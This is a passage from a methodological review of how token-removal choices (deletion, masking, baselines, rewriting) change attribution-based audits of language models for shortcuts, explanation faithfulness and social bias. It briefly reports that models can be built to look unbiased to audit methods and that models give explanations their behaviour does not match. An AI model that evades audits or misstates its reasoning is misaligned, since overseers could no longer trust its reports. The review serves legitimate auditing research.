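The removal method can also decide which attribution method looks better. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty measured win rates of 86.4 per cent for attention and 83.7 for gradients under deletion. Under infill, attention fell to 42.6 per cent while gradients stayed at 83.4. Their practical guidelines recommend attention for this kind of task, but for this model that advice is sound only if the auditor tests by deletion. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh found the same problem on Gemma-2b. Their rankings of six attribution methods held steady across several language models that rewrote the text, but differed considerably when tokens were deleted, replaced with mask or unknown tokens, or hidden from attention.

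Using the same removal method throughout does not produce a single winner either. Huang and Chan used zero vectors for every removal and compared nine sets of scores, including random ones. Their own method, Grad-ELLM, came first on comprehensiveness but seventh on sufficiency for both Llama and Mistral.

One reason for such disagreements is that attribution methods can be biased towards certain positions and kinds of token. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for these biases using data with nothing to learn. They generated strings of 20 tokens, for example random mixtures of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They then trained ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, and these did no better than chance on new strings. An unbiased attribution method's top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly over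 the 20 positions and over the kinds of token.

Kamp and colleagues found that the attribution methods did not spread their choices evenly over strings of full stops and commas. They measured the distance from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1. For position, the plain gradient's distance was 0.53 on BERT and 0.66 on ModernBERT, compared with 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME. On ModernBERT, the plain gradient strongly favoured the start of the string, while integrated gradients spread its choices more evenly over positions but preferred full stops to commas.

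Some of the preference for particular tokens may come from the baseline. Kamp and colleagues tested integrated gradients with and without multiplying the result by the input embedding, which equals the factor $x_i - b_i$ when the baseline is the zero vector. In all six pairings of model and dataset, the multiplied version had the stronger preference for particular tokens. This is probably because multiplication favours tokens whose embeddings lie far from zero, in which case a different baseline would favour different tokens. The study varied the attribution method but not the baseline, so it can't confirm this.

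An auditor can use a majority vote to spot an outlying method, but not to confirm that the other methods are unbiased. Kamp and colleagues found some support for distrusting outliers. The method that differed most from the others on position was also the furthest from an even spread in all six pairings, and the same was true for kinds of token in four of six. This is partly arithmetic, because if five methods are close to an even spread, the method furthest from them will also be far from even. However, low disagreement was not a clear sign of low bias.

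The experiment also assumes that the models treat all positions alike. A network trained on random labels can still depend on the first token, and an attribution method that shows this dependence would be faithful. The methods disagree on the same trained model, so they can't all be measuring the same thing, but this doesn't show which of them is wrong.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness failed to reveal the plain gradient's bias because their averages were close to zero for all the methods. Kamp and colleagues conclude that the two measures don't suit models that have failed to learn their task. A simpler reason is that both measures used changes in the probability of the correct label, and when labels are random, these changes cancel out on average whichever tokens the test removes. Using the probability of the predicted label instead would avoid the problem.

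They found milder preferences for position in a task the models had learned almost perfectly, recognising statements about cause and effect. Each input joined three sentences, and the dataset contained all six orders of each trio, so the most important token should have appeared equally often in the first, second and third sentences. With BERT, it appeared somewhat more often in the last. An audit that compares words at the start of a text with words at the end should therefore check whether the ranking stays the same when the order changes.

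### Stated reasons compared with attributions

Auditors can also ask a model to explain its answer and compare the explanation with the model's attributions. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, do this with a measure they call CC-SHAP. They calculate Shapley values for the same input tokens twice, once for the model's answer and once for its explanation. When the explanation has many tokens, they scale the input tokens' contributions to each one and then average them. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two resulting sets of values, which is 1 if they are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

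Calculating Shapley values for CC-SHAP involves editing the inputs by masking tokens, although Parcalabescu and Frank count the lack of specially edited inputs as an advantage of the method. Their comparisons cover 11 models, five tasks and eight other tests, but not different ways of masking.

An example in SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation* shows how the software's default mask, an ellipsis, can affect the scores. GPT-2 reads a sentence about scientists discovering a herd of unicorns, which stops just before naming where they live, and the software scores how much the words contribute to "cave" as the next word. The log odds of "cave" rise from −12.6 with every word masked to −2.9 for the full text. The software attributes 79 per cent of that rise to the last two words, "in a", and 19 per cent to "herd of unicorns". "In a" matters because a noun can follow it, whereas almost anything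 can follow an ellipsis. A model asked to explain "cave" would more likely mention the unicorns, and its explanation would then seem unfaithful.

Masking can also make a model look more consistent than it is. Suppose an answer depends only on one word and its explanation only on another, so the words' contributions are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and their cosine similarity is 0. If the mask token adds 1 to each word's score for both the answer and the explanation, the scores become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the similarity rises to 0.8. Whether masking raises or lowers the similarity depends on whether it affects the answer and the explanation in the same way.

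On e-SNLI, the average CC-SHAP scores for explanations written after the answer ranged from −0.11 to 0.18 across the 11 models. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had negative scores before chat training and positive scores after it. These averages are so close to zero that a modest effect of masking could change their sign. Results also varied widely across the other tests. For the smaller Llama 2 model without chat training, the share of e-SNLI explanations classed as faithful ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test.

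Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all such tests, including their own, measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. A model could rely on the same words for its answer and its explanation but process them differently. An explanation can therefore get a high CC-SHAP score even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison on a much larger scale, with more than 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations from two Llama models. It used LIME with a padding baseline and integrated gradients with an embedding baseline. For Llama-3.1-8B on common-sense questions, the average rank correlation between the attributions for the answer and those for the explanation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with integrated gradients. Cosine similarity, by contrast, was higher with LIME (0.08) than with integrated gradients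 (0.02).

The two methods also disagreed about which explanations were most consistent. The model wrote five explanations for each answer, and LIME and integrated gradients ranked the same one first about 20 per cent of the time. Their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would produce the same figures on average.

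They then trained the models to prefer explanations that scored well. Training on LIME's scores improved consistency as measured by LIME but mostly not as measured by integrated gradients, and the reverse was also true. Admoni and colleagues conclude that each attribution method captures a different notion of importance. But LIME and integrated gradients had different baselines in this experiment, so the padding could account for part of the difference. Running LIME again with deletion would help show how much of the difference comes from the baselines rather than the methods.

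*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares SHAP values with the reasons models give for their predictions of bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences from tabular data. The three models averaged between 0.53 and 0.64 on a measure of accuracy where guessing scores 0.5. When a model is barely better than guessing, a mismatch between its stated reasons and its attributions is hard to interpret, because the model may have no stable way of deciding for either to describe.

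An auditor can test stated reasons without removing any words. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps another model to predict what the first will do in a similar case. The similar cases were mostly real records, such as two patients whose descriptions differ in at most two features, so the inputs contained no masks or gaps. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

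$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 11 to 37 per cent.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the next case wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car run into four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it preferred not to intervene, but it chose to swerve when the men and women changed places.

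This test measures whether stated reasons predict behaviour in similar cases, not how much each word contributed to one answer. It also requires choosing how similar the comparison cases should be. Mayne and colleagues varied the number of features that could differ between cases, and the explanations remained helpful.

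## Verdicts on reliance on shortcuts

Tests of faithfulness rarely have a known right answer, but a researcher can create one by planting a shortcut in the training data and confirming that the model has learned it. The researcher can then check whether an attribution method finds the shortcut.

### A pattern in the data and a pattern the model uses

A model *relies* on a shortcut if changing the pattern, while leaving the right answer as it is, would change the model's score.

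A strong pattern in a dataset does not prove that a model trained on it relies on that pattern. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) examine MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs labelled entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. When the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no", 83 per cent of pairs are contradictions. The odds of a contradiction are about 4.9 to 1 for these pairs and about 0.5 to 1 for others, an odds ratio of 10. Yet they could not confirm that BERT or RoBERTa relied on this pattern after training on MNLI.

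A verdict that a model relies on a shortcut pattern needs evidence about the model, and most of that evidence comes from removing the pattern. It also needs a judgement that the pattern is irrelevant to the task, which can't come from attributions. Word-level attributions can also miss shortcuts that aren't words. In MNLI, for example, pairs that share many words are more often entailments, and that overlap isn't a property of any single word.

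### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which four attribution methods score the word "eastwood" differently. One gives it the highest score in the review, two give it the lowest, and the fourth gives it a score in the middle. A developer who suspected the classifier of relying on people's names wouldn't know which method to trust.

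To get a known answer, they planted shortcuts as follows:

1. Invent tokens that don't occur in the data. In the simplest shortcut, "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
2. Copy some real texts, insert the tokens at random positions and set the labels to match. This makes the dataset 20 per cent larger.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Test both models on new texts that all contain the shortcut.

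The BERT models trained on the enlarged data were right on 99.9 per cent of these texts on average, so they had learned the shortcut. The models trained on the original data were right on only 50 per cent, so nothing else in the texts predicts the label, and the models that learned the shortcut must be relying on the planted tokens. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points.

Bastings and colleagues also planted two harder shortcuts. In the *token in context*, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if a third invented token is present. In the *ordered pair*, both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label. For both shortcuts, they also put single invented tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the model would not treat a text as special just because it contained one.

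They planted each shortcut in three datasets: SST-2, IMDB and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Each attribution method then ranked the tokens in every test text. For the single-token shortcut, the measure is the share of texts in which the planted token ranks first.

### What the baseline alone changes

Bastings and colleagues ran integrated gradients in eight configurations, with a zero or mask baseline, the logit or the probability as the score, and 100 or 1,000 steps. For the single-token shortcut in BERT, the planted token came first in these shares of texts:

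| Score | Baseline | Steps | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Zero | 100 or 1,000 | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Logit | Mask | 100 | 71% | 99% | 69% |
| Logit | Mask | 1,000 | 71% | 99% | 70% |
| Probability | Zero | 100 or 1,000 | 29% | 59% | 41% |
| Probability | Mask | 100 | 48% | 80% | 27% |
| Probability | Mask | 1,000 | 48% | 80% | 28% |

Switching from the zero baseline to the mask token raises the figure by 28 to 42 points when the logit and 100 steps are held fixed. On IMDB, an auditor who looks only at the top-ranked word would miss the planted token in 41 per cent of reviews with the zero baseline and in 1 per cent with the mask token.

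Looking further down the ranking wouldn't help an auditor much. On IMDB with the zero baseline, the planted token came first in 59 per cent of reviews, but its average rank was 105, so it must have ranked about 255th on average in the rest. A random ranking gave an average of 120, which implies that a typical review has about 240 tokens. The planted token was therefore usually near the bottom when it wasn't at the top. An auditor who goes by the sign of the attribution score could even conclude that the token counts against the label it determines.

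The mask token's advantage over the zero vector depends on the score. At 100 steps, with the logit as the score, the mask token did better in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut and tied in the other two. With the probability as the score, it did better in three and worse in six. The probability changes fastest where the model is undecided, so attributions based on it mainly reflect the part of the path where the probability is near 0.5. Advice to use the mask token is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the score.

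The zero baseline gave the same results for both scores and both numbers of steps. These results match those of a simpler method that uses no path and multiplies the gradient at the real input by the input. BERT's rescaling step may explain this. If the path shrinks the position vectors along with the word embeddings, the rescaling undoes the shrinking, and the network processes nearly the same input along the whole path. The path would then contain almost no information about what happens when a word is absent.

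Padding gave inconsistent results across datasets. With the logit, it ranked the single token first in 79 per cent of SST-2 texts, more than the mask token did, but in only 28 per cent of IMDB reviews and 36 per cent of toxicity comments.

The best baseline also changed with the model. Bastings and colleagues repeated the experiments on an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. On the toxicity comments with the token-in-context shortcut, the two planted tokens filled 95 per cent of the top two places with the zero baseline, 71 per cent with the unknown token and 68 per cent with padding.

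LIME was less sensitive to the removal method when the shortcut was simple. With 3,000 altered texts per explanation, it ranked the single token first at least 93 per cent of the time in BERT, whether it deleted words or replaced them with the mask or unknown token. On SST-2, it ranked the token in context first 88 per cent of the time with the unknown token, 63 per cent with deletion and 62 per cent with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the unknown token worked better because, unlike the mask token, it occurs during fine-tuning.

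The length of the gradient vector at each token, which requires no baseline, beat all of these on BERT, scoring 99 per cent or more in seven of the nine combinations. On the LSTM, it scored only about 50 per cent on the two-token shortcuts. A score of 50 per cent can mean that a method always finds one of the two tokens and never the other.

Each result comes from a single trained model, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Planted shortcuts are also easier to find than natural ones, because they predict the label perfectly and consist of tokens with no other meaning. The test counts hits but not false alarms, which can occur because every ranking has a top word, even when the model relies on no shortcut. A fuller test would run each attribution method on the model trained without the shortcut as well, and check that the planted tokens do not rank at the top.

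Pezeshkpour and colleagues found single-token shortcuts in SST-2 only 12 to 13 per cent of the time. Bastings and colleagues put this down to averaging the gradient over embedding dimensions, which lets positive and negative values cancel out. An auditor who took the low figure at face value might have concluded that attributions can't find shortcuts.

Later experiments planted natural words instead, tying actors' names in film reviews to a label. In language models, certain attention heads (the units that determine which tokens a position draws on) focused on the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Switching off those heads tests the model's reliance on the name without changing the text, although it puts the network into an unusual state.

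### Searching for natural shortcuts with the mask token

Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, looked for shortcuts that nobody had planted. They ranked the words of a text by integrated gradients, then masked them one by one, least important first, until the predicted label changed. The words still visible just before the change became a candidate shortcut, such as "don't like" for the label "negative".

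They then applied the candidates to real, unmasked texts. A candidate counted as a shortcut if the model usually gave the expected label to texts containing its words, was usually right to do so on data like its training data, and did worse than its average on such texts from another source. In a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, the search found that "never" and "not" in the second sentence push the model towards "contradiction", as earlier research had reported. It also found that "soon" and "is always" push it towards "neutral", which was a new finding.

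The mask token affects where this search stops. If the model labels a text of mask tokens "neutral", a neutral prediction may never change, however many words the search hides. Haraguchi and colleagues acknowledge that the search then returns the last remaining word, which may not be a trigger. Both new findings involve the label "neutral", so it would be worth checking what the model predicts for a fully masked pair.

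The checks on real texts can't fully correct such errors, because they measure only whether a word and a prediction occur together. The model labelled 97.5 per cent of product reviews containing "worst" as negative, but those reviews probably contained other complaints too. The search also requires a model with a mask token, which rules out most current language models.

### Redacting identifiers from tool results

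Large language models that use software tools can learn shortcuts from the tools' output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Tool Traces in Agentic LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to predict whether an immune cell receptor binds a given peptide (a short protein fragment). Each prompt contained the protein sequences and the results of five analysis programs.

The measure is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen binding pair above a randomly chosen non-binding pair, with ties counting half, so chance is 0.5. On 4,898 test pairs whose peptides were not in the training data, the model's AUROC was 0.8136. A comparison model without the tool results had an AUROC of 0.4928, so the first model seemed to have learned to use scientific evidence.

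Liu and colleagues then trained simple text classifiers on the tool results. A classifier given all five results scored 0.4876, but one given only the third tool's result scored 0.6365. The useful text was a fragment of a file name containing the database identifier of a protein structure. Identifiers starting with 21 tended to belong to binding pairs and those starting with 17 to non-binding pairs. A lookup table that used only the first two digits, and no biological information, scored 0.6967.

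This established that the data contained a shortcut, but not that Qwen relied on it. To test reliance, the researchers replaced every identifier with a placeholder and ran the same model again. As a *control redaction*, meaning the removal of comparable text that isn't under suspicion, they replaced the peptide sequences. They also replaced headers, tags and field names as a broader check:

| Text replaced | AUROC | Replacements per prompt |
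|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8136 | 0 |
| Identifiers | 0.4972 | about 10 |
| Peptides | 0.8152 | 13 |
| Headers, tags and field names | 0.5189 | about 731 |

The counts in the last column include duplicate copies of the prompt's fields, so the model itself may have received fewer.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model depends on the identifiers. The peptide control supports this conclusion, because it made slightly more replacements without reducing performance, so placeholders alone don't ruin the model's predictions. But the test peptides were new to the model, which may have learned to give that part of the prompt little weight. If so, a placeholder there would be unlikely to disrupt its predictions. The peptide result therefore doesn't show that a placeholder inside a file name would be harmless.

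The format redaction raises a bigger doubt because it lowered the score almost as much as removing the identifiers did, even though it did not target them. An edit can therefore bring this model close to chance without removing the suspected shortcut.

One explanation for the drop is that a prompt with hundreds of placeholders is far from anything in the training data. Another is that the model uses field names such as "complex_id" to locate the identifier, in which case the drop is compatible with reliance on the identifier. Liu and colleagues present the format redaction as a sensitivity check, not a clean control, and concede that any redaction may shift the input distribution. The model gave a valid answer in every condition, but this only shows that it could still follow the answer format.

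Because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a placeholder that lowered every score equally would not change it. But the model answers with a whole number from 1 to 10, so a placeholder that pushed most answers down to 1 would create ties and move the AUROC towards 0.5, even if the model's internal ranking still favoured the right pairs. Publishing the distribution of answers, or ranking the pairs by the probabilities of the ten numbers, would reveal this.

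The simple classifiers also don't explain Qwen's score on the fifth test group of peptides. None of them scored above 0.504 there, including the one for the tool with the file name. Qwen scored 0.8322, then fell to 0.4858 when a placeholder replaced the identifiers. Qwen may have learned something about the identifiers that short text fragments don't capture, such as numerical ranges, or the placeholder may have disrupted its use of other evidence. The group has only 42 binding pairs, so the scores are imprecise, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

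Reliance on the identifiers remains the more likely explanation, because they predict the label across groups and the model did no better than chance without them. It is less certain how much of the drop from 0.81 to 0.50 is due to this reliance.

### Controls that would separate reliance from disruption

An auditor could tell the two explanations apart with edits for which they predict different scores:

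| Edit | If the model relies on identifiers | If the placeholder disrupts the model |
|---|---|---|
| Use another placeholder, such as "unknown" | Stays near 0.50 | May recover |
| Swap in a random valid identifier from another test pair | Falls to about 0.50 | Stays near 0.81 |
| Swap in an identifier from a pair with the opposite label | Falls below 0.50 | Stays near 0.81 |
| Make about ten replacements elsewhere in file names and similar fields | Stays near 0.81 | Falls |

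Trying another placeholder is the easiest of these checks and the least informative. If the score stays low, the model may rely on the identifiers, or both placeholders may disrupt the model.

A random valid identifier is more informative because the prompt still looks normal. The auditor has to replace the old number everywhere it appears, using the same new number each time, or the prompt will contradict itself. The strongest test uses identifiers from pairs with the opposite label. If the model relies on identifiers, its scores should follow the borrowed ones, so binding pairs should tend to get lower scores than non-binding pairs. General damage to the prompt would push performance towards 0.50 but would not be expected to push it below.

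The format result needs a separate test of whether it depends on how many headers and field names are replaced. The auditor could replace 10 per prompt, then 100, then all of them, leaving those next to the identifiers until last. A gradual decline in performance would suggest that damage accumulates with each replacement, while a sudden fall at the final step would suggest that the model relies on the adjacent names to find the identifier.

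Comparing the suspected words with random sets of the same size, as faithfulness tests do, would add little here. In a long prompt, most random sets would consist of ordinary numbers and words, and removing ten such items would rarely break a file name. The control has to match the edit's location and type as well as its size.

### Rewriting the text to remove a pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava replace the text with a rewritten version that lacks the pattern but keeps the right answer, rather than using placeholders. GPT-4o first read batches of unlabelled examples and proposed patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. For MNLI, it proposed 625 patterns, which Ravuru and Srivastava cut to ten by merging duplicates and testing the rest for a correlation with a label, including on held-out data.

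GPT-4o then rewrote texts containing each pattern. The code checked that the pattern was gone, and a different model, Qwen3-32B, labelled the new text without seeing the intended label. If either check failed, GPT-4o rewrote the text again. According to the second sentence of one contradictory pair, neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because no one knows the style. In the rewrite, the temples cannot use the form because the style is unknown. This removes "neither", "nor" and "no one" but keeps the contradiction.

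For each pattern, Ravuru and Srivastava compared the model's probability for the associated label before and after the rewrite. They counted the pattern as a shortcut the model uses if the average fell by more than 3 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Five of them show how loosely the odds ratio tracks the outcome:

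| Pattern | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | 3.49 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | 2.86 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was", then "no" or "none" | 5.39 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "nothing" | 8.05 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
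| "Always", "all" or "every", then "never", "none" or "no" | 10.01 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The last pattern failed mainly because of its small sample. Its average change of −7.4 points is close to the −7.9 for negation, but it had only 27 rewritten pairs, compared with 421. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the test had little power but still lean towards concluding that the models don't use the pattern. The data don't support a verdict either way. The null result for RoBERTa on the third pattern is more convincing, with 78 pairs and a p-value of 0.91.

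Rewriting can also introduce error by changing the right answer. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept their label, but only 45 of the 50 MNLI-style pairs did. Most failures were slight shifts towards "neutral", such as "never" becoming "rarely". If one rewrite in ten no longer fits its original label, and the model correctly lowers that label's probability by 80 points, the average falls by 8 points without any reliance on a shortcut, which is as large as the effect for negation.

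RoBERTa's results partly reduce this concern. Both models received the same rewrites, and RoBERTa's scores barely changed for three patterns that affected BERT. Changed labels should have affected both models, so they probably don't explain BERT's reaction to those three. The comparison doesn't resolve the concern for the six patterns that both models passed. As a direct control, GPT-4o could paraphrase the text while keeping the pattern, which would show how much rewriting alone changes the score.

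The size of each effect is also uncertain because GPT-4o removed several patterns at once when a text contained more than one. The rewritten sentence about temples, for example, counts as evidence for four patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each figure as an upper limit on the contribution of a single pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested words that should not be shortcuts. In BERT models for film reviews, none of the five groups of sentiment words tested on SST-2 or the eight tested on IMDB passed, with average changes of −0.26 and −0.67 points respectively. They expected this because such words express what the classifier is supposed to judge. The models may still use these words, though. A rewrite that removes "excellent" must still be positive, so it has to praise the film in some other way. Deleting "excellent" would remove the praise and could lower the score sharply.

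The replacement also helps explain why Haraguchi and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on sentiment words, classing "Excellent" and "worst" as shortcuts. Their search replaces words with mask tokens, so it finds the words whose removal makes the prediction fail. The two studies also used different models and definitions, so the replacement may not explain the whole disagreement.

The explanation for sentiment words does not fit another of Ravuru and Srivastava's results. In a toxicity classifier, insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any pattern, −66.8 points for BERT, although such a classifier should surely detect insults. Removing an insult may make a comment milder even when it still counts as toxic. The other patterns that passed in this classifier include names of social groups, which are easier to defend as irrelevant to the task.

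Some shortcuts can be checked without removing any of the input. HANS is a set of sentence pairs in which shared vocabulary is often misleading. When the second sentence used only words from the first but did not follow from it, BERT was right on 9.5 per cent of pairs and RoBERTa on 80.5 per cent. These are ordinary sentences, so a mask token or a bad rewrite can't have caused BERT's failure. However, someone must suspect the shortcut before building such a test set, and the result is an error rate for the model, not a score for any word.

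## Verdicts on social bias

A test set like HANS measures a model's error rate, but an auditor who suspects social bias often wants to know whether a sensitive token changed the score of one text. The auditor can remove the token to test whether the model uses it, or replace it with the name of another group to test whether the model treats the groups differently.

Suppose a classifier gives "The Muslim couple next door are a damn nuisance" a toxicity score of 0.80. The auditor flags the model as biased if the attribution of "Muslim" is +0.05 or more. In this invented example, occlusion gives three results:

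| Change to "Muslim" | New score | Attribution | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | 0.70 | +0.10 | Flagged |
| Replace it with a mask token | 0.86 | −0.06 | Cleared |
| Replace it with "Christian" | 0.62 | +0.18 | Flagged |

Deletion and masking both test whether the classifier uses the word, but they lead to opposite verdicts. The swap can't settle which of them is right, because it tests whether the classifier treats religions differently. A classifier could use the word but treat all religions alike, scoring the comment 0.80 with any religion named and 0.70 with none. Another could score it 0.80 with "Muslim", 0.80 with the word deleted and 0.62 with "Christian". Its removal attribution for "Muslim" would be zero, even though it treats the two religions differently.

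The comparison group in a swap is also a baseline. If "the Jewish couple" scored 0.78, the attribution would be +0.02 and the auditor would clear the model.

An auditor can also run occlusion on both versions of the comment and subtract one attribution from the other. Deleting the religion leaves the same text in both cases, so "Muslim" gets +0.10 and "Christian" gets 0.62 − 0.70 = −0.08, a difference of 0.18. With the mask token, the attributions are −0.06 and −0.24, and the difference is again 0.18. The altered text's score cancels out in the subtraction, so the result equals that of the swap under either removal method. This requires both versions to leave the same altered input, and they don't if one religion's name has more tokens and therefore leaves more masks. The result also doesn't hold in general for Shapley values, which depend on texts where other words are missing as well.

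A classifier can be right to use an identity term. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) compares "I hate women" with "I hate oranges". Only the first is hate speech, so a perfect classifier has to use the word "women". *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019) reports that replacing all identity words with one special token made a toxicity classifier worse at its main task, possibly because the replacement also removed useful information.

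Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, distinguish treating groups differently from guessing a person's group from a stereotype. A model that assumes a doctor is a man has the second fault, even when the text contains no identity term to remove or swap. They compute attributions for units inside the network, using an activation of zero as the baseline.

### Can attributions detect unfair predictions?

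In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether the attribution of a sensitive token predicts how a model's output changes when one group is swapped for another. They used online comments from the Civil Comments and Jigsaw datasets that mention race (black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish). They left out comments with slurs, since a slur is reasonable evidence of toxicity.

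They fine-tuned two encoder models, BERT and RoBERTa, as classifiers. They also prompted three autoregressive models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to say whether a comment was toxic. For each comment they calculated two numbers. *Sensitive-token reliance* is the attribution of the sensitive token, or of the one with the largest absolute value if there are several. *Individual unfairness* is the change in the predicted label's probability when the comment names other groups:

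$$\text{IU}(x) = \left|\,f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f\big(x^{(g')}\big)\right|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group in the original comment, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment about group $g'$. In the example with Muslims and Christians, the unfairness is 0.18. With three groups, differences can cancel out. If the comment scored 0.80 for Muslims, 0.62 for Christians and 0.98 for Jews, the unfairness of the Muslim version would be zero.

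Wang and colleagues then correlated reliance with unfairness, separately for each group and predicted label, and averaged the absolute correlations. They did this for 16 variants of 11 attribution methods. Several methods produce one number per embedding dimension, and the variants combine these either by taking the mean or by taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), which discards the sign. For race in Civil Comments, the average correlations included these:

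| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 norm | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that occlusion and the L2 variants detect biased predictions well. This conclusion is better supported for BERT than for Qwen3-4B, where even a correlation of 0.32 means that reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in unfairness. KernelSHAP took less than half as long as occlusion on both models, which suggests that it ran them on very few altered inputs. This may explain its poor result.

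The L2 variants probably do better because unfairness doesn't depend on the direction of a token's effect. A sensitive token can push a prediction either way, and swapping it changes the probability in both cases. In the invented example, an auditor who flagged any attribution of at least 0.05 in absolute value would flag the classifier under all three changes. That would remove the disagreement, but a masked score of 0.78 would bring it back.

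Attribution scores can work well for finding biased predictions. Wang and colleagues divided 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions on race-related comments into two halves by the L2 norm of the gradient at the sensitive token. Swapping the group changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half. They also asked the model whether stereotypes had influenced its answers. The model answered yes for only 86 of the 4,000 predictions, and those were less unfair than the rest.

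Part of the gap between the halves may be unrelated to identity terms. When a model is nearly certain, any change to the input moves its probabilities less, so both the gradient and the effect of a swap are smaller. An auditor could estimate how much this contributes to the gap by correlating unfairness with the attribution of a random word in the same comments.

Occlusion's success is also less surprising than it looks, because it has nearly the same form as individual unfairness. Occlusion with absolute values measures how much the score changes when the sensitive token is removed, and individual unfairness measures how much it changes when that token is replaced with another group's name. The two results could differ, mainly if the model responds strangely to the baseline.

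That makes the baseline important, but the study doesn't test its effect. Wang and colleagues report using Captum to generate most of the scores but don't name the baselines. If they kept Captum's defaults, the baseline for BERT was padding or a zero vector. The correlations therefore show differences between attribution methods, not between baselines.

### Faithfulness, model choice and debiasing

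Wang and colleagues found no clear link between how faithful an explanation is and how well it detects bias. On BERT, occlusion with absolute values had the highest correlation with unfairness but nearly the lowest comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. DecompX, which traces each token's contribution through the network, had the highest comprehensiveness but a correlation of only 0.40. The researchers point out that faithfulness tests mask words across the whole input, while the unfairness measure swaps only the sensitive tokens.

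The evidence for this conclusion is stronger for BERT. The methods' rankings by comprehensiveness and by correlation with unfairness have a correlation of about −0.04 for BERT but 0.56 for Qwen3-4B. The test on Qwen3-4B also replaced words with padding, which can change a model's score on a bias test even when no word is missing. Neither result supports choosing a method for a bias audit by its faithfulness score alone.

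Attributions were worse at comparing models. Wang and colleagues took seven versions of each encoder model and four of each autoregressive model, most of them treated to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average reliance on sensitive tokens in a validation set and checked the ranking against unfairness on the test set. No attribution method consistently matched a simpler one, which swapped groups in the validation set and measured unfairness directly. The simpler method ranked the autoregressive versions perfectly, though a random ranking of four versions would be perfect one time in 24.

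They suggest that bias treatments change a model's behaviour in ways that also alter its attributions. Baselines may be another reason. Two versions of a model may respond differently to padding or a zero vector, and that difference would count towards measured reliance even if both versions treated the groups alike. Within one model, the response to the baseline would matter less if it were similar for all comments.

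Wang and colleagues also trained models with a penalty for relying on sensitive tokens. The penalty reduced several measures of unfairness, usually with little loss of accuracy. Occlusion and most L2 variants could still detect biased predictions in the penalised BERT models, but attention became much less useful, especially when the penalty had used attention scores. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that models can be built to look unbiased on altered inputs, so auditors can't assume these methods will always detect bias.

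### Two removal methods and six toxicity classifiers

Balkır and colleagues come closer to varying the removal method in a bias audit. They trained six BERT classifiers on three datasets, using labels for hate speech or for abuse in general, and then explained the classifiers' correct predictions on hateful sentences about women and Muslims.

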